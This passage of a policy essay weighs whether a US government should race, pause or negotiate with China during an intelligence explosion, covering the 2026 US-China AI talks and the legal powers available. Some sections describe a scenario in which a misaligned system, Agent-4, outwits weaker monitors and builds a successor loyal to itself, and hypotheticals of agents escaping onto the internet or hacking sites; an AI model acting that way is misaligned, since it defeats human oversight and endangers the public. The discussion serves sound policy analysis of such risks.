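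| Length of sprint | Ordinary progress OpenBrain makes | Lead if DeepCent stays at 10 times | Lead if DeepCent then reaches 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60 days | 30 days |
| 30 days | 750 days | 105 days | 52 days |
| 60 days | 1,500 days | 150 days | 75 days |
| 90 days | 2,250 days | 195 days | 97 days |

A 30-day sprint would give OpenBrain 45 more days for safety work if DeepCent got no faster. But DeepCent's systems are improving too. If its pace had doubled by the end of the sprint, OpenBrain's lead would be only 52 days, less than at the start.

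The sprint would also make the safety work harder, because OpenBrain's researchers would have to examine a system about two years of ordinary progress ahead of the current one. If they already struggle to understand the current model, it would probably be better to stop now with a 60-day lead than later with a 105-day lead. Racing first makes more sense if the lead is only a week or two, which is too short for useful safety work, or if the next model would be much better at checking other models.

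A government could also choose a pace between full speed and a halt. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that deliberately "paced" automated AI research could still improve AI much faster than today. A companion article, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, says it is not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. It also says any policy should avoid putting cautious labs and countries at a disadvantage, which supporters of keeping a lead could accept.

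### Who would decide that the lead is large enough

Everyone who could call off the race would have a reason to continue it. The company would be winning customers, and the president could take credit for beating China. Intelligence agencies would know most about the rival, but a Chinese lab can hide its internal deployment, as an American one can. If the agencies thought the lead was between one and six months, a nervous official would plan for one month and keep racing.

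A government that speeds up to stay ahead could find it hard to stop, even with good information. Officials can justify continuing whether the lead is small, because they must not lose it, or large, because the strategy is working. In AI 2027, the executives and researchers who oppose a slowdown argue that a two-month lead is too small to allow one, but they never say how many months would be enough.

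Companies have sometimes been willing to lose ground, as Anthropic was when it held back Mythos and OpenAI was when it paused in September. These examples are some evidence that a government might also be willing to pause, but the companies were mostly risking customers. A president who thought a pause might let China win a decisive military advantage would find it much harder to order one.

A government that intended to slow down would have to set the stopping point before it started helping. It could choose a capability, such as the first model that can do the work of the company's best researchers, because officials can test the model in front of them more easily than they can measure a secret Chinese project. The government could lend the company the extra computers on the condition that it lose access to them at that point, unless a board outside the project voted to extend the loan.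 A president might still overrule the board, but doing so would break a written commitment, and everyone involved would know it.

Neither Clayton nor Trump has proposed such a rule. Without a stopping point, Clayton's claim that being first would help the country deal with the risks could justify racing for as long as a rival exists, even though it sounds like an argument for using a lead well.

### If the systems are already misaligned

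Extra computers help whoever is doing the research, and in AI 2027 that is Agent-4, which also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. More chips would let OpenBrain run more copies of Agent-4 and more of the experiments Agent-4 needs to build a successor loyal to itself. The United States would seem to be winning while it lost control of the system meant to protect it. The extra computers would also help anyone at the company who was secretly using the systems to gain power.

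Supporters reply that stopping an American system wouldn't stop a Chinese one, which might be misaligned too. They would rather have the most advanced system where American officials can inspect it. Some of the new computers could also be used for supervision. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that a monitor that takes a tenth as much computing power to run as Agent-4 could check a tenth of Agent-4's work with 1% of the company's computing power. By the same arithmetic, 10% would let it check almost everything.

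But checking everything doesn't help much if the monitors can't understand what they see. In the scenario, copies of the older Agent-3 already review every line of code and report anything suspicious, but Agent-4 is much smarter than they are, and the humans can barely follow the research.

The supporters' reply is therefore a good reason to give the company more computers for testing and monitoring, but not to let a suspect model use them to build its successor. Officials could include that restriction in the offer from the start. The company would then have to work without the model, its best researcher, until the tests were finished, and the country would have to rely on its existing lead.

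## The case for contacting the rival government

A president can guard an American lab, stop it or give it more computers, but can only ask the Chinese government to take those steps at a lab in China. Supporters of contacting Beijing think an early message could prevent a conflict that neither side wants. Opponents think it would give away America's most valuable secret.

### What a warning could prevent

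Chinese intelligence might notice the American response before it learned the cause. It might see guards arrive at several data centres overnight and a leading company disconnect some of its networks. The American government may only be containing a dangerous system, but Chinese leaders could think it was preparing to use a new weapon. If they expected an attack, they might act first, and a prompt explanation from the American government would give them a reason to wait.

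The AI systems could also start the crisis. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who doubts that either government could currently convince the other that a similar intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. China would be more likely to believe a warning that arrived before it discovered the intrusion, since a later one would sound like an excuse. A warning might also help end the intrusion, because Washington could not switch off copies of the system running on computers in China.

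A message could also propose a mutual pause. The United States and China have about 90% of the world's most advanced AI computing power, according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, so a deal between them would cover nearly every important lab. Suppose the American lead is 180 days. If only American labs pause for 60 days, the lead falls to 120. If China pauses too, it stays at 180. If China promises to pause but secretly carries on, the lead falls to 120, the same as if the United States had paused alone. A government that had already decided to stop its own labs would therefore risk little of its lead by asking China to stop too.

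Before the September 2026 talks between the two governments, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged officials to discuss slower development. It suggested they first find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, worked to keep America ahead in AI but thinks such intense competition is a reason for diplomacy. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, he calls it deeply irresponsible for the two countries to race without discussing the risks.

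### What silence protects

A message might be the first proof China receives that an intelligence explosion is possible. Chinese leaders could respond by pooling Chinese companies' computers. If that doubled the pace of Chinese research, a 180-day lead would become a 90-day lead. China's shortage of advanced chips would make this difficult, but China could also try to steal the weights. A message that named the lab would help Chinese spies or saboteurs choose a target.

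China might also learn all this and still not believe the explanation, because a government planning a cyberattack would have good reason to claim beforehand that its AI systems were out of control.

Some supporters of talks with Beijing would stop well short of a mutual pause. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels and a search for shared concerns, because neither would constrain American development. But it warns against drifting towards enforceable limits, which other countries could use to catch up. Under its advice, a president could warn China about a runaway system, but not offer to stop American research in return for a Chinese promise.

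Whether silence is useful depends on how much China already knows. If Harris and Harris are right about Chinese spying on the American labs, Beijing might learn of the intelligence explosion before the White House does, and silence would only keep it from hearing the American explanation. If they are wrong, silence could protect an American lead of months. American officials might not know which is true, so a sensible message would be one that does little damage in either case.

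The case for contacting China also depends on what officials have discovered. If the systems seem to be under control, there may be nothing urgent to warn China about, and the case for silence is strongest. If agents may have escaped onto the internet, China could be harmed within hours, and officials could describe the danger without explaining how the systems work. If someone inside the government is using the systems to gain power, officials would first have to make sure that this person was not handling the communication with Beijing.

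### What the two governments agreed in September

In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to begin government talks on AI. The last official dialogue had taken place two years earlier, according to Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. On 20 September he proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

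Xi visited Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), noted that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans beforehand for an incident channel, an agreed line by which the two governments can quickly tell each other about a serious AI event. Later that night the White House published a fact sheet, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry followed with its own list of outcomes. Both included the incident channel and a regular dialogue.

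| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

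The two texts match on nearly everything except the name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, and the Chinese ministry's statement, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, neither confirms nor denies that Xi accepted it. This could cause confusion in an emergency, because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. A Chinese official might think an "SI incident" had to involve such a system, while an American official meant any dangerous AI.

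The agreement also left the details for later. On 3 October, a week after both governments announced the channel, the headline *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington had yet to propose.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Earlier in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

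The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored.

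The Chinese state news agency Xinhua published China's account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026). In it, Xi asks for closer communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump lists super intelligence alongside farm products and energy as an area for cooperation. It mentions neither the military agreement nor the incident channel. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) likewise reports no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's version.

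Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least a minimum of limits on AI. Asked what he meant by a minimum, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). Back in Washington he announced "joint guardrails", but he also said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

It is unclear whether the talks promised for November took place. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. For now, the channel is best seen as agreed but not yet built, because neither government has shown publicly that it works.

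### What counts as an incident, and who would answer

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would have to give the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the channel. Bessent is an obvious contact for negotiations, but a treasury secretary does not normally command the people who would trace a cyberattack or shut down a data centre.

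The governments do not seem to have published a deadline for replies either. A slow reply would be most dangerous if agents were spreading through Chinese networks, since they could do a lot of damage in two days.

The biggest gap in the talks may be unreleased work inside companies. Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports Bessent saying that future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside governments. An intelligence explosion that went as its developers planned would involve neither. The exchange Bessent expects on testing models before release might also miss it if the company used the model only internally.

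The governments could write a broader definition. For example, each could promise to tell the other when AI systems were doing most of a lab's research. But the country that was ahead would have to announce its lead, and it is hard to imagine either president agreeing to that. A promise to report AI systems that had escaped their operators' control, or that might have entered the other country's computers, would be easier to accept because both sides would want to receive such a report. It would cover the most urgent emergencies but would not require either country to disclose an intelligence explosion that was under control.

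### Hotlines that worked and calls that nobody answered

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how slow their ordinary communications were. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024, Lawfare) describes how the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a telegraph messenger, and how the ambassador could only pray that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. Leaders used the hotline during the Six Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

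A hotline message from 1967 is a close precedent for an AI warning. After Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet forces could watch where the aircraft went, so Moscow did not have to rely entirely on his word.

American and Chinese defence officials have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but it has not always been dependable. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said Beijing had refused a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry blamed the United States for failing to create the right atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing refused in protest, when a call was most likely to be useful. It might do the same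 if American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, hope to make contact more reliable through regular meetings. One of their models is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss how to avoid accidents at sea. They argue that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But in August 2022 China cancelled a round of the maritime talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House.

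Practice would still help with non-political failures. American and Soviet operators tested their line every hour, so they would have noticed a broken machine long before a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy likewise want Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking" before the first AI emergency. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* suggests starting with easy exchanges of information and building up to technical cooperation. A harmless weekly test message would be even easier, and it would show who answers and how long they take.

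### China's public position on slowing down

Chinese leaders talk about human control and cooperation far more than about slowing development. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). In July, he told a conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

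China also wants the United Nations to lead on AI rules. At a Foreign Ministry briefing on 28 September, a journalist suggested that the new channel reflected American thinking, since Washington preferred limited warning arrangements while China had long supported broader international rules. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should be the main channel but that China was also willing to talk to the United States (etnet, *《中美關係》中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通*). In November, when asked about an AI supply chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, his colleague Mao Ning called AI the common property of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive groups (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

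*America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* reports that Chinese diplomats have floated the idea of "pausing" AI, and that Xue Lan, a Chinese policy scholar, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, have called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. Washington could therefore raise a pause without surprising anyone. But none of these statements is an offer to slow Chinese research, so Washington could not assume that Xi would agree.

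Trump has given two different accounts of what China wants. Before the September summit, he said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. After the talks, he said the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*.

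### One message to Beijing

Suppose a system at an American lab has been running its own research against instructions, and some of its agents may have reached the internet. The government has cut off the system's network access and ordered a 60-day pause at every leading American lab. Washington could send Beijing five statements.

| What Washington says | What Beijing could check | How Beijing might misread it |
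|---|---|---|
| AI agents from an American lab are acting outside their operators' control | Very little at first | The United States is preparing an excuse for a cyberattack |
| They may have entered Chinese computers, and these technical signs would reveal them | Nearly all of it, by searching Chinese networks | Washington wants to learn what Chinese defences can detect |
| The US government did not order any intrusion | Whether the agents behave like a known American operation, but not who gave the orders | A state attack that went wrong |
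| American labs have stopped large training runs and the use of AI for AI research | Perhaps a fall in power use at some sites | The work has moved to a secret site |
| The United States asks China to stop the same work for 60 days | Its own labs, but not whether Washington would keep its side of the bargain | An attempt to freeze the American lead |

The technical signs should come first because China can test them without trusting anyone. They might include the internet addresses the agents use, the accounts they have taken over and samples of their code. If Chinese engineers found the agents where Washington said to look, they would have reason to take the rest of the message seriously. The signs would also reveal something about how the agents work, but much less than the weights or training methods would.

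The pause would be far harder to prove. Even inspectors inside an American lab would struggle to confirm it, and China would have none there. Washington could invite some, but opponents of disclosure would object that they might also be spies. A pause that depended on such visits would probably take longer to arrange than the emergency allowed. The first message could therefore ask for help finding the agents and propose the pause separately, so that a Chinese refusal to stop research did not delay the search.

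Chinese officials would also interpret the message based on what they already believed about American motives. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. Someone who believed that could take a request for a pause as evidence that American labs were in trouble, and conclude that China should speed up.

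Washington could misread Beijing's reply just as easily. Six hours of silence could mean that Beijing was hiding an attack of its own, or that a junior official was still looking for someone with the authority to respond. Detailed questions about the agents could come from engineers who needed the answers or from spies who wanted the technology. A suggestion to involve the UN might seem like a delaying tactic even though it matched what China had said for years. If China proposed a pause longer than 60 days, Trump might take that as confirmation that China only wanted to stop American progress. To reduce these mistakes, American officials could decide how long to wait for a reply, which questions to answer and whom to call if the first person did not pick up, all before sending the message.

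## What the law would let a government do in the first days

No American statute deals with an intelligence explosion. A president who discovered one would have to base each order on laws that Congress passed to supply armies, punish foreign enemies or keep secrets, and the company could ask a judge to block it. These laws work fairly well for getting information and keeping technology away from foreigners, but much less well for stopping research or taking over a company.

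### The steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman feared that the army would run short of steel, so on 8 April he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The companies complied but challenged the order in court.

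The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and he found that neither gave Truman the power he had used. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants during labour disputes and decided against it.

Judges now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done:

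- If Congress has authorised an action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events.
- If the action goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb".

Jackson concluded that Truman had gone against the will of Congress. A pause or security takeover that no statute authorized would probably fall in the zone of twilight. The government would argue that a president must be able to respond to a sudden attack. That argument would be persuasive if AI agents were breaking into power companies, but much less so if the systems were only improving quickly.

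An outright seizure would be harder to defend. The original Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The act therefore no longer authorizes the confiscation that Ackerman wants. A court could also read the lapse as a refusal to permit seizures, although letting a power lapse is less explicit than voting it down.

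One seizure power from that period survives in the Military Selective Service Act. The president can order goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and can take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them. But the law covers "articles or materials", which may not include an AI model. The government also can't seize a plant until the company has refused an order.

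### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) would be the government's most useful law, if it is still in force. An extension moved its expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026), and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expected Congress to deal with the many authorities expiring on 11 December through a large year-end package, another short extension or a mix of the two. The DPA could still lapse, as it did in October and November 2025 and for about ten months from October 1990.

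Despite its name, the act covers technology and public health as well as military equipment, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The act gives the president three powers that matter here.

A priority order requires a company to put the government's order ahead of other customers' orders. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that for an AI company this would mean giving the government faster access to the same product other customers get. The government uses this power regularly, including for software. Under Commerce Department rules, a company normally has ten working days to accept or reject even the highest-rated order, but an emergency order can cut this to hours.

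Allocation is a much broader power, which lets the president direct materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War the government used it to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories, but has barely used it since. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and critical to defence, and that defence needs cannot be met otherwise without serious disruption.

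The DPA also lets the government demand information, using subpoenas, sworn testimony and inspections of a company's premises. President Biden used this power in a 2023 order that made AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights, but Trump later revoked the order.

Anyone who wilfully disobeys a DPA order risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the threat of prison would matter more to its executives.

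Congress may soon narrow these powers. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would allow priority and allocation orders only after the government had declared a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This requirement would barely delay a president, who can declare a national emergency within hours.

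Four provisions of the DPA continue even if the rest expires (Congressional Research Service, 2026). One lets companies make voluntary agreements that help national defence, and gives them a legal defence against antitrust claims if they follow the rules. Labs that wanted to pause together could try to use it, which might solve the antitrust problem that Felstead describes. The attorney general would have to consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and find that nothing less harmful to competition would work.

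These agreements take months to set up, so the labs would need one ready before the discovery. The government's pandemic agreement on medical supplies took effect in August 2020, five months after Trump declared an emergency. When Trump invoked the same provision for munitions in June 2026, the official in charge said he had been working on an agreement since around September, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

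### Letters that control exports

The Commerce Department can send a company a letter requiring it to get a licence for particular exports, usually because of a risk that someone will use them for weapons, military intelligence or another listed purpose. This is one of the fastest legal tools the US government has, because the department doesn't have to publish a rule or consult the industry first. In August 2022 it used such a letter to stop Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, from selling its best chips to China without a licence, effective immediately.

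Export controls can also affect work inside an American office. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, though permanent residents and refugees are exempt. If Harris and Harris are right about how many researchers are Chinese nationals, a strict licence requirement could force most of the staff in some parts of a lab to stop work immediately.

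But the order would still let American staff use the model. The company could move foreign employees to other work and continue its intelligence explosion with the remaining staff. It could also dispute whether model weights are covered, because they are neither source code nor instructions that a person can follow. Letting someone type questions into a model may not transfer any technology.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies in court. A company would have to argue that officials had violated the Constitution or gone clearly beyond the statute, which is harder than showing that they had acted unreasonably. This is one reason officials might choose an export letter even when their real concern was domestic. In June 2026 the government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

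### Emergency economic powers after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president block transactions and freeze property after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come largely from abroad, and the property must involve a foreign country or foreign national. The president could sign an order the same day to cut off a Chinese buyer, or a foreign cloud company suspected of helping to steal the weights.

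IEEPA is a law about foreign threats, so the government would struggle to justify using it against a model that an American company had trained in America for its American staff to use. Its lawyers could point to the company's foreign shareholders, since the law covers property in which a foreigner has "any interest", or argue that the threat was China's likely response. The president can confiscate property under IEEPA only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners involved in them.

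A recent Supreme Court ruling makes ambitious readings of IEEPA riskier. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a case about tariffs Trump had imposed under the act, the Court decided on 20 February 2026 that IEEPA gives presidents no power to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which Chief Justice John Roberts said "cannot bear such weight" (quoted in SCOTUSblog, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, 2026). He also noted that no earlier president had claimed this power under the act.

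Rozenshtein thinks the same reasoning could limit the DPA. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they accept that an agency has a vast new power. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on this doctrine, so the doctrine didn't have a majority in the tariff case. Still, a president who claimed that a law about factory orders let him halt AI research would invite the same objection. He would have a better answer under the DPA than under IEEPA, because Congress clearly meant the DPA to let the government direct American industry.

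### Secrecy orders and communications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 would probably be of no use. It lets the government forbid an inventor to reveal something described in a patent application if publication would harm national security. Several thousand of these secrecy orders are in force. But an AI company usually keeps a better training method as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. Even if it did apply, it could keep using the method under a secrecy order, which would only stop it from telling others.

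A 1934 law also gives the president emergency powers over communications. In a national emergency, the president can close or take control of radio stations. He can do the same to wire communications, but only if there is a war or a threat of war. During the First World War, Congress let Woodrow Wilson take over the country's telephone and telegraph companies, and the Post Office ran them for a year.

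A president might use the 1934 law to disconnect a data centre whose AI agents were spreading online. No court has decided whether the law covers the internet, and a runaway American system is not obviously a threat of war. Disconnecting the data centre would also leave the research running on the computers inside.

### Compensation and free speech

The Fifth Amendment entitles a lab's owners to compensation for a seizure, but they would usually have to hand over the property first and sue for the money later. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, and that a company cannot use the Fifth Amendment to block the government from using them if it can seek compensation afterwards. A lab could therefore win a large payment for its weights years after losing control of them.

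Pausing research would be much cheaper for the government than taking the lab. In 2002 the Supreme Court decided that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Judges have to weigh the cost to the owner, what the owner could reasonably expect and the purpose of the rule. A 60-day pause that left existing products on sale would probably not require compensation under that test.

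The government might not have to compensate a company for destroying a dangerous model. As Japanese troops approached Manila in 1941, the US Army blew up oil companies' storage terminals to keep them out of enemy hands. The companies sought compensation, but in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to pay for the terminals. The government could make a similar argument if it had to erase weights that were about to be stolen or that were helping a system to escape. The argument would be much weaker if officials erased the weights only as a precaution.

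The company could also invoke the right to free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A federal appeals court agreed with him in 1999 that source code could be protected speech, though it later withdrew the opinion to hear the case again. Other courts have since accepted that code can be speech, while letting the government regulate what the code does.

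Model weights are harder to defend as speech because nobody can read them and learn what the author thinks. An order to stop using a model inside the company would restrict the operation of a machine more than anyone's speech. A free-speech claim would be stronger against an order forbidding employees to warn the public. Rozenshtein thinks forced retraining would also raise serious questions, because a company could say the government was making it express values it rejects.

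### How soon a judge could block an order

A company can ask for a temporary restraining order on the day it receives the government's demand. Rozenshtein cites the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects a company facing a DPA order to obey under protest and go straight to court, where a judge could sometimes suspend the order within days. A restraining order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14 before holding a fuller hearing.

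The company would have to show that it was likely to win and that money could not repair the harm it would suffer before the case was decided, such as losing its lead during an intelligence explosion. But the judge must also consider the public interest, and judges are reluctant to overrule officials who say national security is at stake. The government might also present classified evidence that the company's lawyers could not see.

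A government that loses in court may still be able to continue what it was doing for months. The day after Truman seized the steel mills, a judge refused to intervene. On 30 April a second judge ordered the government to return them, but an appeals court suspended that order within hours. The government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. In that time, a lab whose research ran at ten times the ordinary pace could make 550 days of ordinary progress. A trade court ruled against Trump's tariffs in May 2025, but higher courts let him keep collecting them for almost nine more months.

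The delay matters more for some orders than for others. If a judge lifts a pause after two weeks, the company has lost two weeks of work. If officials have spent those two weeks studying a copy of the company's model weights, a judge can order them to delete the copy, but they will still know what they learned from it.

### Five orders the president might give

The easiest step is to demand information. Officials could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to ask for records of internal deployment, safety tests and the pace of research, and expect some answers within days. The company could object that the demand was too broad. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that businesses must normally have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review an inspection demand before they are punished for refusing it.

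The voluntary system would not be a good substitute. The Cairo Review explains that an executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing but invited companies to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release. A company that planned to keep a model for its own research would have no release date, so the invitation would not apply.

Officials could visit a lab quickly but would find it harder to stay. The DPA's inspection power allows visits for a defined purpose, not a permanent presence. A company with classified contracts already has to let security officials inspect the places where it does that work, but its main research may happen elsewhere. If AI agents had broken into someone's computers, the FBI could get a search warrant within hours and copy the evidence. Inspectors who wanted to remain for weeks would almost certainly need the company's consent.

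Halting internal deployment is much harder. American companies don't need a licence to train a model or use it themselves, so officials have none to revoke. Their best option would be an allocation order. Under the Commerce Department's rules, officials can use one type to make a company stop producing something or stop using particular materials, services or facilities. They could try to use such an order to forbid the use of a lab's chips for automated AI research.

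One precedent dates from October 1942, when the War Production Board ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to mines the war effort needed more. The board relied on a law whose allocation clause had almost the same wording as the one in the Defense Production Act. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the mine owners no compensation.

Unlike the gold order, a pause in AI research would not be meant to relieve a shortage. The Commerce Department's rules reserve allocation orders mainly for shortages that priority orders can't solve. The government could say it needed the chips to test the model or protect the power grid, but a judge might think this was an excuse if most of the chips then sat idle.

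The president could stop the work anyway and ask Congress to approve the pause afterward. Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country on 6 March 1933, using a doubtful reading of a First World War law. Three days later, a new law approved what he had done. If Congress approved a pause, the president's legal position would be strongest under Jackson's test. But many bankers were glad to close because frightened customers were withdrawing their money. An AI company about to overtake all its rivals would have more reason to fight a pause.

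The DPA may let the government insist on better terms for a product a company already sells, but it is less clear that the government can demand a new product, such as a model's weights. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the department decides otherwise. A lab that sells access to its models over the internet could say it has never sold the weights. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said the government had never used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

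Officials who wanted a security takeover could avoid this argument by leaving the weights where they were and guarding them. They would still need the company's agreement to control its building access, networks and staff list, though a company afraid of Chinese spies might agree within hours.

The president would need an act of Congress to run the company. The Cairo Review mentions a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, but a draft bill gives a president no legal authority. The 1933 bank bill shows that Congress can pass a law in a day when nearly everyone agrees there is an emergency. Members who had just heard of an intelligence explosion might not reach that kind of agreement.

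| Power | What it could achieve | Speed | Likely challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA information demand | Records, testimony and inspections | Issued in a day, answered in days | The demand is too broad |
| DPA priority order | Government work goes first | Hours to ten working days | The company doesn't sell what officials want |
| DPA allocation order | Chips move to other work or stop | Days to weeks | There is no shortage, and Congress never clearly allowed this |
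| Export control letter | Foreign staff and sites lose access | Immediately | Weights are not covered technology |
| IEEPA order | Dealings with foreigners stop | Same day | The threat or property is not foreign |
| Invention secrecy order | An inventor keeps quiet | After a patent application | The company never filed one |
| Communications powers | A data centre goes offline | Same day | The law doesn't cover the internet, or there is no threat of war |
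| New act of Congress | Almost anything, including running the company | One day at best, probably weeks | The owners want compensation |

Fear of these powers would often be enough to make a company comply. Rozenshtein points out that an official with a credible threat may not have to win in court. A lab that depends on government contracts, export licences and friendly regulators could agree to a pause that no judge would have enforced. This lets the government act faster in a real emergency, but a president could also force a company to do something unlawful without anyone challenging the order in court.

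In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want Congress to prepare proper powers before they are needed. They would avoid heavy regulation now and spend almost without limit on expert staff, secure information-sharing and flexible legal authority. They say this preparation takes years, and that an unprepared government would be more likely to regulate harshly or incompetently once it noticed the danger. Some critics want much stricter rules immediately, while others think the market should decide.

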